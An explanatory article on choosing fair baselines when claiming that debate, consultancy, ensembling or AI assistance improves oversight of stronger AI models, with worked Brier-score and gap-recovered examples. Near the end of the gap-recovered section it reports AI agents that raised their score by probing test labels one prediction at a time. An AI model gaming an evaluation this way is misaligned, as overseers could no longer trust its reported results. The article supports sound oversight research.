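# Choosing fair baselines for claims that aggregation or amplification improves AI oversight

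## What it means to say that combining judgments or adding AI help improves oversight

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces, such as whether an answer is correct, a piece of code works, or a proposed action is safe. Developers need these checks during training, when people's ratings of a model's answers determine which behaviour the training reinforces (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Users need them when deciding whether to accept an answer. In both cases, the judge must be able to tell good work from bad, and may not be able to once the model knows more than the judge does.

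Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They can judge others without being able to perform them, such as a backflip in a robot's body. People cannot judge the results of a third group unaided, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. The paper's example is Go, where nobody much weaker than the best program can look at one of its moves and say whether it is good.

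Researchers have proposed helping the judge by pooling several judgments, having models argue in front of the judge, or giving the judge an AI assistant. Papers on each approach report improvements over a baseline, which is the method whose score the researchers subtract from the new method's score to get the gain they report.

### How the proposals work

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure in which a judge, either a person or a weaker model, evaluates a stronger model's output. Experiments often use a weak language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a study that took about five million model calls.

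**Ensembling** means collecting several judgments of the same question and combining them by a fixed rule, usually a majority vote for answers and an average or median for probabilities. The judgments can come from different people, different models, or repeated runs of one model, whose output varies from run to run. The aim is for their errors to cancel out. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason for starting with means and medians when pooling people's forecasts of world events. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, which is no better than one judge.

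Ensembling does not require a stronger model. **Amplification** uses AI help to let an overseer judge work that the overseer could not judge alone. Researchers call this amplified or scalable oversight, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists AI critics, debate and iterated amplification among the proposed mechanisms. Despite the similar name, iterated amplification is a narrower idea, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions.

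The most familiar kind of amplification is **AI-assisted judgment**, in which a person decides with an AI's help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied it for fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their assistant could show the human rater its verdict, confidence and explanation, or only search results and evidence. A person and an AI can also contribute to the same decision without interacting. In the hybrid scheme of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), both answer every item, and a rule based on their calibrated confidence determines which answer to use.

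In **consultancy**, one model argues for one answer to a judge, who may ask questions before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate. Two versions are in use, and they make very different baselines. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters pick the answer, and they pick the wrong one half the time. Kenton and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one, to imitate a worst case of RLHF in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), this arrangement can induce automation bias, the habit of going along with a machine. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chose itself, so it defends a wrong answer only as often as it chooses one. This is much closer to ordinary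 use, in which someone reads a chatbot's answer and decides whether to believe it.

**Judged debate** adds an opponent. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them won.
5. Training rewards each model for winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

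Irving and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who knew nothing about passports at the start can now decide after following one line of argument, instead of every consideration that bears on vacations. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which they treat as an empirical question for any given setting.

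Irving and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that compares a judge who hears a debate with one who works alone. The judge can do only polynomial-time computation, meaning its running time grows at a manageable rate as questions get larger. Alone, it can settle questions in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, by inspecting answers directly. With optimal debaters, it can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. They call this an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

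Later experiments changed the rules of debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* assigned the debaters their answers and let the judge speak between turns. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution and a critic agree or disagree with it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, and pointed out that after training it is enough to take the opening answer and skip the argument. Most of the later experiments measure something else. Those of Kenton and colleagues, for example, prompt existing models to debate and record how often the judge is right, as a proxy for how useful the judge's verdicts would be in training.

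**Multi-agent discussion** is also called debate, which causes confusion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Several models answer a question independently, then in each following round they read one another's latest answers and may revise their own. After the last round, a rule, typically a majority vote, combines the answers into one. There is no judge, and the models are peers, often copies of one model, with no instruction to defend opposite sides. The purpose is to get a better answer from them, whereas judged debate is meant to let a weaker party supervise a stronger one. A result about one is therefore poor evidence about the other, and they need different baselines. Multi-agent discussion with zero rounds is a majority vote, so comparing the discussion with that vote shows whether it helped. For judged debate, the natural first baseline is the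 judge answering alone.

A study can both combine judgments and add AI help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed debates to panels of three to seven judges, who then deliberated or voted. A gain from such a design could come from the debate, the pooling, or both, and a single baseline is not enough to tell which.

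### Accuracy and the Brier score

When the judge picks an answer, the usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the judge gets right. If every question has two options, guessing gives about 50%, so the useful part of the scale runs from 50% to 100%.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that judge accuracy relative to consultancy is the wrong measure for alignment purposes. This objection has some force, because a protocol meant for training should reward the stronger model for being truthful, and a judge's accuracy on pre-written arguments is only indirect evidence that it does. Most debate experiments nevertheless report accuracy.

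The Brier score measures how close forecasters' stated probabilities are to the outcomes. It distinguishes a forecast of 51% from one of 99%, which accuracy would count as the same answer. For a yes/no question, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who said 75% scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if the event happened and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 if it did not. Scores are averaged over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25.

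A forecaster cannot expect to do better by shading the truth. If the real chance of the event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero when the forecaster reports *q*. The second term does not depend on the forecaster and is largest for events close to a coin flip. Everyone therefore scores worse on uncertain questions than on easy ones, and Brier scores from different sets of questions are weak evidence of who forecasts better. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which pools forecasts from weaker language models, therefore scores the single and pooled forecasts in each comparison on the same questions.

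Brier scores are reported on two scales that are easy to confuse. The original formula, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, "no" as well as "yes". For a yes/no question, this gives exactly double the short version's score, so the range becomes 0 to 2. The forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015 used the original formula. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) calculates a score of 0.125 for the same 75% forecast, where the short version gives 0.0625. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), on a later IARPA competition, also reports scores between 0 and 2, and there an uninformed forecaster who gives each of two outcomes a 50% probability scores 0.5.

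A Brier score of 0.30 is worse than always forecasting 50% on the 0-to-1 scale, but much better than that on the original 0-to-2 scale. Even specialists make mistakes here. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) prints the two-outcome formula for a 60% forecast that came true but gives the result as 0.16, when the sum is 0.32. The difference between two Brier scores also doubles on the longer scale, but the percentage improvement stays the same, so percentage improvements are safer to compare across papers.

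### A gain is a difference between two scores

A claimed gain in accuracy is the new method's accuracy minus the baseline's. For Brier scores, where lower is better, the order of subtraction is reversed so that a positive number still means an improvement. If the method stays the same but the baseline changes, the gain changes by exactly the difference between the two baselines' scores.

The same protocol can have several correct gains, depending on the baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that judges are right 75% of the time after watching a debate, 60% after an assigned consultancy and 72% when they answer alone, while the strong model's own answers are right 85% of the time. Debate then gains 15 points over consultancy and 3 points over the judges alone, but loses 10 points against the strong model. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in real experiments. Debate beat assigned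 consultancy on every task, but had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone on text questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The researchers noted that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

A version of this problem appears in Brier's 1950 paper. Its ten example forecasts of rain score 0.19 on the original scale, where lower is better. Brier compares them with those of a forecaster with no skill who gives the same probability every day. It rained on three of the ten days, so the best constant is 30%, which scores 0.42. But nobody could have known that figure beforehand. A forecaster relying on past climate records might have said 20%, which would have scored 0.44. The gain is 0.23 over the constant chosen in hindsight and 0.25 over the one chosen in advance. The difference is small here, but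 it comes entirely from using the outcomes to choose the first baseline.

The baseline of a judge answering alone can be measured in more than one way. Kenton and colleagues ran it as a separate condition, in which the judge model saw only the question and the two possible answers. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, which measures the change within the same person. Both designs guard against crediting the debate with what the judge already knew.

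A flattering baseline in oversight research can do more harm than overstating a paper's result, because people may come to rely on the check. Suppose a strong model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and a protocol raises a judge's score from 70 to 88. The protocol gains 18 points over the unaided judge, but a judge who accepted all the model's answers without checking, a policy known as deference, would have scored 90. An organisation that saw only the first comparison might deploy a more powerful model, relying on a safeguard that does no better on this measure than trusting the model.

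Deference catches none of the ten wrong answers. A judge who rejects six of them, along with eight right answers, scores 88 but may still be worth having where a missed error does serious harm. Training is one such case. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

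## Choosing the comparison that a claim needs

Since one result can be a gain against one baseline and a loss against another, the choice of baseline should follow from the claim. Researchers can make that choice in three steps:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that names who or what improves.
2. Ask what cheaper explanation would produce the same score.
3. Make that explanation the baseline and measure it.

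Debate may appear to help people judge scientific statements when they already knew the answers. Carro and colleagues ruled this out by comparing each judge's answers before and after the debate. They also arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who took part in an assigned consultancy. Guessing can still explain part of the rise. A debate that only confused judges into guessing would have brought them to 50%, which accounts for 8.7 of the 16.3 points.

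Sometimes a simpler explanation for a method's success is one of its ingredients, such as the training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer" model that answers questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and shares the assistant's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The observer might do well because it shares those weights, or simply because its training data was good. To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained two larger, unrelated models on the same data, since whatever those models achieve cannot come from shared weights.

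A third case comes from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model beat both unaided people and the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less often right when they exchanged more than one turn with the model. This suggests that people may just have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not, rather than learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones, as it had seemed. This rule takes no skill at checking a model's work, and it stops helping once people know nothing that the model does not. The matching baseline would apply the rule mechanically, using the person's own answer where the person is confident and the model's answer everywhere else.

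### Five common claims and their baselines

| Claim | Cheaper explanation | Baseline it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It helps the judge | The judge would have been right anyway | Unaided judge |
| The judge adds something | The strong model's answers were already good | Strong model alone |
| Talking adds something | Several answers beat one, even without discussion | The same answers combined without talk |
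| The group beats its members | One member is good enough to do without the others | Best individual chosen beforehand |
| This is the best use of the budget | The method spent more | Best known method at equal budget |

Two of the baselines are easy to get wrong. To test whether talking adds something, researchers must combine the answers that participants gave before they talked, because a fresh set could differ by chance. To test whether the group beats its members, they must choose the best individual by scores on earlier questions, because the top score on the test questions themselves is partly luck.

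Many claims concern one part of a protocol, and the baseline for such a claim is the same protocol without that part. Elasky and colleagues ran several comparisons of this kind in a study where judges had to say whether a model's solution to a coding or logic problem was correct. Their main baseline was open consultancy, which differed from their debates only in having no critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five debater-judge pairings and had no effect in the other two.

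They then tested simpler explanations for the gain. If it came from extra computation, a second consultant should have done as well as a critic, but on the coding problems it did not. If it came from the back-and-forth of argument, removing the rebuttals should have reduced it, but in the three pairings that benefited, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time without them. The study therefore supports the claim that one independent critique helps some judges, but not the claim that an exchange of arguments does. The judges in those three pairings also scored within three points of the critic, so there is little sign that they improved on it.

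### One debate result against four baselines

The numbers in this example are invented. A team runs debates on questions with two possible answers and measures how often each method gets the answer right.

| Method | Accuracy | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 58% | +16 |
| Unaided judge | 60% | +14 |
| Judge after debate | 74% | |
| Strong model alone | 80% | −6 |
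| Majority vote over five samples from the strong model | 83% | −9 |

The team can truthfully write that debate helps the judge. The 16-point gain over consultancy is the biggest in the table but the least useful, because 2 of those points measure the harm that consultancy did: judges scored 2 points lower with it than with no help.

The team cannot claim that the judge improves on the strong model's own answers. Out of every 100 questions, the judges must have rejected at least six right answers from the strong model, and they caught too few wrong answers, if any, to make up for it. Debate is also not the best use of the budget if one debate uses about as much of it as asking the model five times.

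In real experiments, too, the choice of baseline can turn a gain into a loss. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to a model whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Their accuracy after talking to the model was 16 points higher than when they worked alone, but 4 points lower than the model's.

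Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, give enough figures to check several claims at once. They took questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one of them was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its answer before a weak judge. In the new protocol, the two models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. On average:

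- the unaided judge scored 19.6%
- the judge scored 49.2% after a debate
- the judge scored 57.0% after reading separate arguments from both models, with no interaction
- the judge scored 62.1% under the new protocol
- the stronger of the two models scored 64.6% alone.

The paper's headline result is a gain of 12.9 points over debate. But the new protocol scores 2.5 points lower than the stronger model alone, averaged over a gain of 2.7 with one pair of models and a loss of 7.9 with the other. The judge contributed almost nothing, because the two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer 605 times out of 607.

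In this experiment, the judge's score rose from 19.6% unaided to 49.2% with debate, but debate also cut the full list of options to two candidate answers, one of which was right. Guessing at random between those two would score 50%, so on average the shorter list explains the entire gain. Debate scores ranged from about 33% to 69% across the conditions, so the arguments may have helped in some and hurt in others. A fairer baseline would have been a judge who saw the two candidate answers without any arguments.

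### The share of the gap closed

Researchers often report how far a method has moved from a low reference score towards a high one. In the invented example, with the unaided judge as the low score and the strong model alone as the high one, debate closes

(74 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 70%

of the gap. That sounds like success, yet the method is more trouble than accepting the model's answer and is right less often.

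The measure comes from a setting where this problem does not arise. Burns and colleagues introduced it as **performance gap recovered** in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which asked whether a strong model can learn from a weak model's imperfect labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. Its score is the weak performance.
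2. Have the small model label new examples, and train a large model on those labels. This gives the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. This gives the strong ceiling.

The share recovered is then

(weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its weak teacher, and a value of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks.

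In that experiment, the ceiling represents correct answers to questions that people cannot judge. People will not have those answers, so falling short of the ceiling is no reason to reject a method. In the debate example, the "ceiling" is the strong model's own answer, which anyone can accept without holding a debate. A share below 100% then means that debate does worse than simply accepting that answer.

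Even in the original setting, a method can recover a large share of the gap and still be a poor choice. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore pairs that share with an "outperforming ratio", which divides the error of a strong model trained directly on a small set of correct labels by the error of the strong model trained on weak labels. Suppose the weak teacher has an error of 40%, the student trained on its labels 12%, and the ceiling model 5%. The student has recovered (40 − 12) / (40 − 5) = 80% of the gap. If training on the few correct labels available would have given an error of 10%, the ratio is 10/12, or 0.83. When the ratio is below 1, the direct method is more accurate and cheaper.

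The share also depends heavily on which low score the researchers pick. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% under ordinary training of this kind and at 74.7% when a critic argued against each solution before the verdict. It reached 77.3% when an automatic answer checker supplied the reward. The paper's headline figure is a performance gap recovered of 45%, or 2.1 of the 4.7 points between ordinary training and training with the answer checker.

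Here the low score is that of the competing method, ordinary training. If it were the weaker model's own accuracy on the problems, 66.7%, then ordinary training would have closed 56% of the gap and debate 76%, a difference of 20 percentage points instead of 45. Both figures come from the same 2.1-point difference in accuracy. The researchers call the effect small and put more weight on their finding that accuracy held up under debate as training continued, but fell under ordinary training.

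The share is unstable when the gap between the two reference scores is small. If they are 2 points apart, an error of 1 point in the method's score moves the share by 50 percentage points. If the weak model outscores the ceiling, the denominator is negative and the share is meaningless, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes of some of its own results. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports the share for several weak models but draws no meaningful insight from how it varied between them.

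A share close to 1 can also fail to carry over to other models and data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set teams of AI agents to maximise performance gap recovered. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached 0.97 in five days, whereas two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas, which had scored 0.78, on a much larger production model, it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise.

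The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. They worked out some test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the mathematics dataset, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. Anyone planning to report a high share on such a dataset should first measure the score from simply choosing the most frequent answer.

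### Floor, ceiling and rival baselines

It helps to sort baselines by purpose. A **floor** is the score without the method, such as the unaided judge's, and a method that does not beat it has not helped. A **ceiling** is the score with the difficulty removed, for example when the judge can see all the evidence. It shows how much room there was for improvement. A **rival** is a sensible alternative use of the same resources, such as accepting the strong model's answer or taking a majority vote.

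In the reading tasks of the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. The floor was the judge answering without the article, the ceiling was the judge answering with it, and the rival was consultancy. Debate beat both the floor and consultancy for all but the weakest judge. No judge did as well after a debate as with the article, which suggests that anyone who can give the judge the article should do that instead.

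Most papers need a floor, a rival and a ceiling, because each alone leaves a question open. A floor alone doesn't show whether the method is worth the resources it uses, and a method that beats its rival may still be worse than no help at all. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat assigned consultancy throughout, but on text questions without a hidden article, the strongest model did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly. A ceiling keeps readers from blaming a small gain on a weak method when the floor was already so high that no method could have gained much.

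Researchers should also check that methods can't exceed the score used as a ceiling. In the invented example, the majority vote scores 83% against a "ceiling" of 80%, so it closes 115% of the gap. A judge who catches some of a model's mistakes and accepts its right answers would also beat the model alone. Researchers should therefore treat the strong model's score as a rival baseline.

### When a new method cannot beat every baseline

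Demanding all this from early research may seem unreasonable, because a new protocol has to compete with methods that developers have refined for years. Kenton and colleagues make a similar argument about their own results. They suspect that language models' usual training favours answering questions directly over judging debates, because users mostly ask questions and benchmarks mostly test answers. Judges with some practice at debates might do better. They also think it sensible to test a protocol on existing models before paying to train new ones with it, even though such a test cannot settle whether the training would work.

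The strong model alone is a particularly demanding baseline, and arguably an unfair one. Accepting everything a model says works well when the model is mostly right and is not trying to mislead anyone, which is true of the models in most of these experiments. Oversight is meant for cases where nobody can be sure of that. A protocol that does worse than simply accepting the model's answers today might still do better with a model that had learned to deceive, but an experiment has to show this before anyone can claim it.

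These are good reasons to publish a method that loses some comparisons, but they do not justify leaving those comparisons out or making a claim that depends on winning them. The researchers can narrow the claim instead. Elasky and colleagues claim only that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. They add that five pairings are too few to establish a law. Carro and colleagues limit their positive finding to human judges. With language models as judges, given no prior beliefs, debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered another's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not statistically significant.

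Reporting the missing comparison usually takes little extra work, because the strong model's own answers are often already in the data. Kenton and colleagues needed these answers to run open consultancy, and they report that the model chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. The team in the invented example could write that debate raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 74%, and that accepting the model's answers would have given 80%.

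## Comparing with one person and with a simple average

Studies of pooled judgment often report that the group's average forecast beat the typical member's forecast. When members give probabilities and researchers use the Brier score, that result is certain before anyone collects data.

### Why the average beats the typical member

Suppose *n* people each give a probability *pᵢ* for an event. Their mean forecast is *p̄*, and the outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Each person's error splits into two parts:

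*pᵢ* − *y* = (*pᵢ* − *p̄*) + (*p̄* − *y*).

Squaring both sides gives

(*pᵢ* − *y*)² = (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² + 2(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)(*p̄* − *y*) + (*p̄* − *y*)².

Now average this over all *n* people. The middle term drops out, because the gaps between the forecasts and their own mean add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(*p̄* − *y*)² = mean of (*pᵢ* − *y*)² − mean of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Variance is never negative, so the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the members' mean squared error. The two are equal only when all members give the same forecast.

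Three people give forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.1167. The variance of the forecasts is 0.0267, and the average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.1167 − 0.0267 = 0.09. If the event had not happened, their mean squared error would have been 0.5167 and the average forecast's would have been 0.49. The gain from averaging is 0.0267 either way, because it depends only on how much the forecasters disagree.

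A group's average can beat its typical member even when no member knows anything, so beating the typical member is no evidence for a method. If ten people pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, each has an expected Brier score of 0.333, while the average of their ten numbers has an expected score of 0.258. Pooling random guesses improves the score by more than a fifth, but the result is still worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%.

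Psychologists once thought this effect revealed something about people. In 1924, Gordon reported that when people ranked objects by weight, their averaged rankings were more accurate than the average person's. According to Clemen's review *Combining forecasts* (1989), it took about twenty years of debate to establish that the result was statistical rather than psychological.

Most people expect the average of several forecasts to be only as accurate as the average forecaster. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, told 96 adults about five forecasters who misjudged attendance at film screenings by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average. When asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 answered 30, the mean of the five errors. That would be right only if all five forecasters always erred in the same direction.

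The guarantee applies to the mean of the members' scores, not to any particular member's score. In the worked example, the best member scored 0.01, far better than the average's 0.09.

### Majority votes have no such guarantee

When judges pick an answer instead of stating a probability, the group can do worse than its typical member. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority is right more often than a single voter if the voters' mistakes are independent and each voter has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if eleven independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time.

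A majority vote can be less accurate than every judge who takes part in it if their mistakes overlap, even when each judge is right more than half the time. Suppose three judges answer six questions. All three get the three easy questions right. On each of the three hard questions, a different judge is right and the other two make the same mistake. Each judge then scores four out of six, but the majority vote scores three.

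Overlapping information can also make a bigger group less accurate. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) used two simple models in which a decision depends on several clues and some of the information is correlated across the group. Accuracy rose steadily with group size in only a minority of the environments, and in the rest a limited and often small group did best. A large majority is also not always a sign of a reliable answer. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared nine domains and found that the relationship between the size of the majority and its accuracy took many different forms.

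A majority vote can do worse than its typical member, so beating that member is a meaningful test, though an easy one when the members are mostly right.

### The best individual, in hindsight and beforehand

Picking the best member by its score on the test questions themselves can make the baseline far too hard, because the top score is partly luck. Researchers may choose this baseline because the typical member is too easy to beat.

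If twenty judges are all truly 70% accurate and each answers 50 questions, their scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of twenty such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer will get about 70 + 1.87 × 6.5 = 82%. That judge's expected score on the next 50 questions is still 70%. A new method with a true accuracy of 78% would therefore appear 4 points worse than the best judge, although it is more accurate than any of the twenty judges.

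The size of this effect depends on the number of judges and questions. With 100 judges instead of twenty, the judge who scores highest by luck gets about 86%. With twenty judges and 200 questions, that score falls to about 76%.

Choosing the best judge on earlier questions removes this luck from the baseline. If judges differ in skill, the chosen judge will usually do better than average on new questions, but not as well as on the earlier ones. Suppose the twenty judges' true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top scorer on the first 50 questions will get about 85%, partly through luck, and can expect about 76% on new ones. The baseline is then 70% for the typical judge, 76% for the best judge chosen beforehand, and 85% for the best judge chosen in hindsight.

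Because one person's score on 50 new questions is noisy, researchers should repeat the selection over many splits of the data, or choose again before each new question.

The most accurate forecaster in one period can rank much lower in the next. Mannes, Soll and Larrick give the example of Sung Won Sohn, whom the *Wall Street Journal* named the most accurate on a panel of roughly 50 economists for the second half of 2005. In the next six months, his forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd.

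A crowd also compares better with individuals over many questions than on one, because many people beat it once but far fewer do so repeatedly. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* covered 1,000 questions in 50 domains. The crowd's answer typically ranked near the 65th percentile of individual answers on a single question, but at about the 85th percentile across all the questions in a domain.

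Beating the best individual chosen in hindsight is impressive, although it is unfair to fault a method for failing to do so. Some of the strongest evidence that discussion can help comes from experiments that used this baseline.

### Groups compared with the same people working apart

Early psychologists found that groups solved more puzzles than individuals, and faster. But four people have four chances to find the answer, whether or not they talk. The right comparison is with a **nominal group**, the same number of people working separately. For a puzzle with a clear solution, the nominal group succeeds if at least one member does.

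If each person solves the puzzle with probability *p*, then *r* people working apart succeed with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*.

With *p* = 30%, the chance that at least one of four people working separately solves the puzzle is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%. A real group of four that solves it 60% of the time does twice as well as one person but 16 points worse than four people working separately.

According to the National Academies Press' *Enhancing Team Performance*, groups that interact freely do not exceed this baseline and generally fall well below it. Researchers call the potential a group loses by working together **process loss**, a term from the psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1972 account of such shortfalls. One cause is social loafing, where people put in less effort when only the group's total is visible. Another is blocking, where members cannot produce ideas while someone else is talking.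 Diehl and Stroebe used blocking to explain why brainstorming groups come up with fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone.

Hill's 1982 review separated four comparisons that earlier writers had conflated. Researchers had compared groups with a single individual, the most competent of several individuals, the pooled answers of several individuals, and mathematical models of what a group should achieve. The review concentrated on experiments that randomly assigned people to conditions, because otherwise the groups might have contained more capable people. It supported Steiner's theory but also found some evidence of process gain, where a group does better than its members' separate abilities would predict.

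In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues asked participants to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers. On each trial, participants proposed an equation in letters and received the answer in letters. They then guessed part of the code and were told whether they were right. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. Scientific American reported that pairs did only as well as two separate people. Groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006), Wiley and Jensen also found that groups of three beat the best individuals in nominal groups, whose members work separately, on letters-to-numbers problems.

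Anyone who solves one of these puzzles can show the others that the answer is right, which isn't possible with many judgments. This also makes the nominal group a practical alternative, because an organiser can collect four separate answers and check them. Nobody can check four election forecasts before the result is known, so counting a nominal group of forecasters as successful because one of the four was right is another score in hindsight.

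Estimates that nobody can check on the spot are better compared with the average of separate answers. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in two experiments that discussion made members individually more accurate. Once the researchers controlled for this, the group's joint estimates were no better than an average. The members had learned from one another, but the group was not especially good at deciding whose answer deserved more weight. Comparing the joint estimate only with answers from before the discussion would not have shown whether the improvement came from individual learning or better weighting.

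### Averaging a few good judges

Someone who has a record of past performance can do more than follow the top scorer or average everyone. Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested a compromise, which is to rank the judges on past questions and average the top few. They used two sources of data:

- 40 datasets from laboratory studies, with nearly 1,400 participants and 31,700 numerical estimates of things such as temperatures, distances and prices
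- about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators, which professional economists made between 1969 and 2009.

For each question, they chose the best member and the small crowd using only earlier results, either from the most recent question or from the longer record. They then divided each method's error by the average member's error on that question. The table shows how much each method reduced error compared with the average member. The small-crowd figures are averages over crowds of two to ten members.

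| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best member on the latest question | 12% | 15% |
| Best member on the longer record | 25% | 10% |
| Simple average of everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Small crowd, chosen on the latest question | 34% | 26% |
| Small crowd, chosen on the longer record | 42% | 24% |

The simple average beat the best member under both rules and in both kinds of data. It beat the best member chosen on the longer record in 27 of the 40 laboratory datasets and for all six economic indicators. Small crowds also beat the best member, but their lead over the simple average was less certain. Only one of the table's four comparisons between small crowds and the simple average was statistically significant in the small crowd's favour, the one for economists chosen on their latest forecast.

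The best group size also varied. Three economists chosen on their latest forecasts were enough to beat the full average, but in the laboratory data it took seven people chosen on the longer record. Trying every size and reporting the best result relies on hindsight again, so the size, like the choice of judges, has to be fixed beforehand.

Another of their experiments tested whether people can exploit differences in skill. Eighty students predicted US interest rates over 24 periods by choosing among 11 economists, with feedback after each period and a bonus for accuracy. Averaging all 11 every time would have given a mean error of 0.48 percentage points. Three of the economists did better over the whole experiment, but the students could not tell in advance whom to follow, and only 16 of the 80 beat the average.

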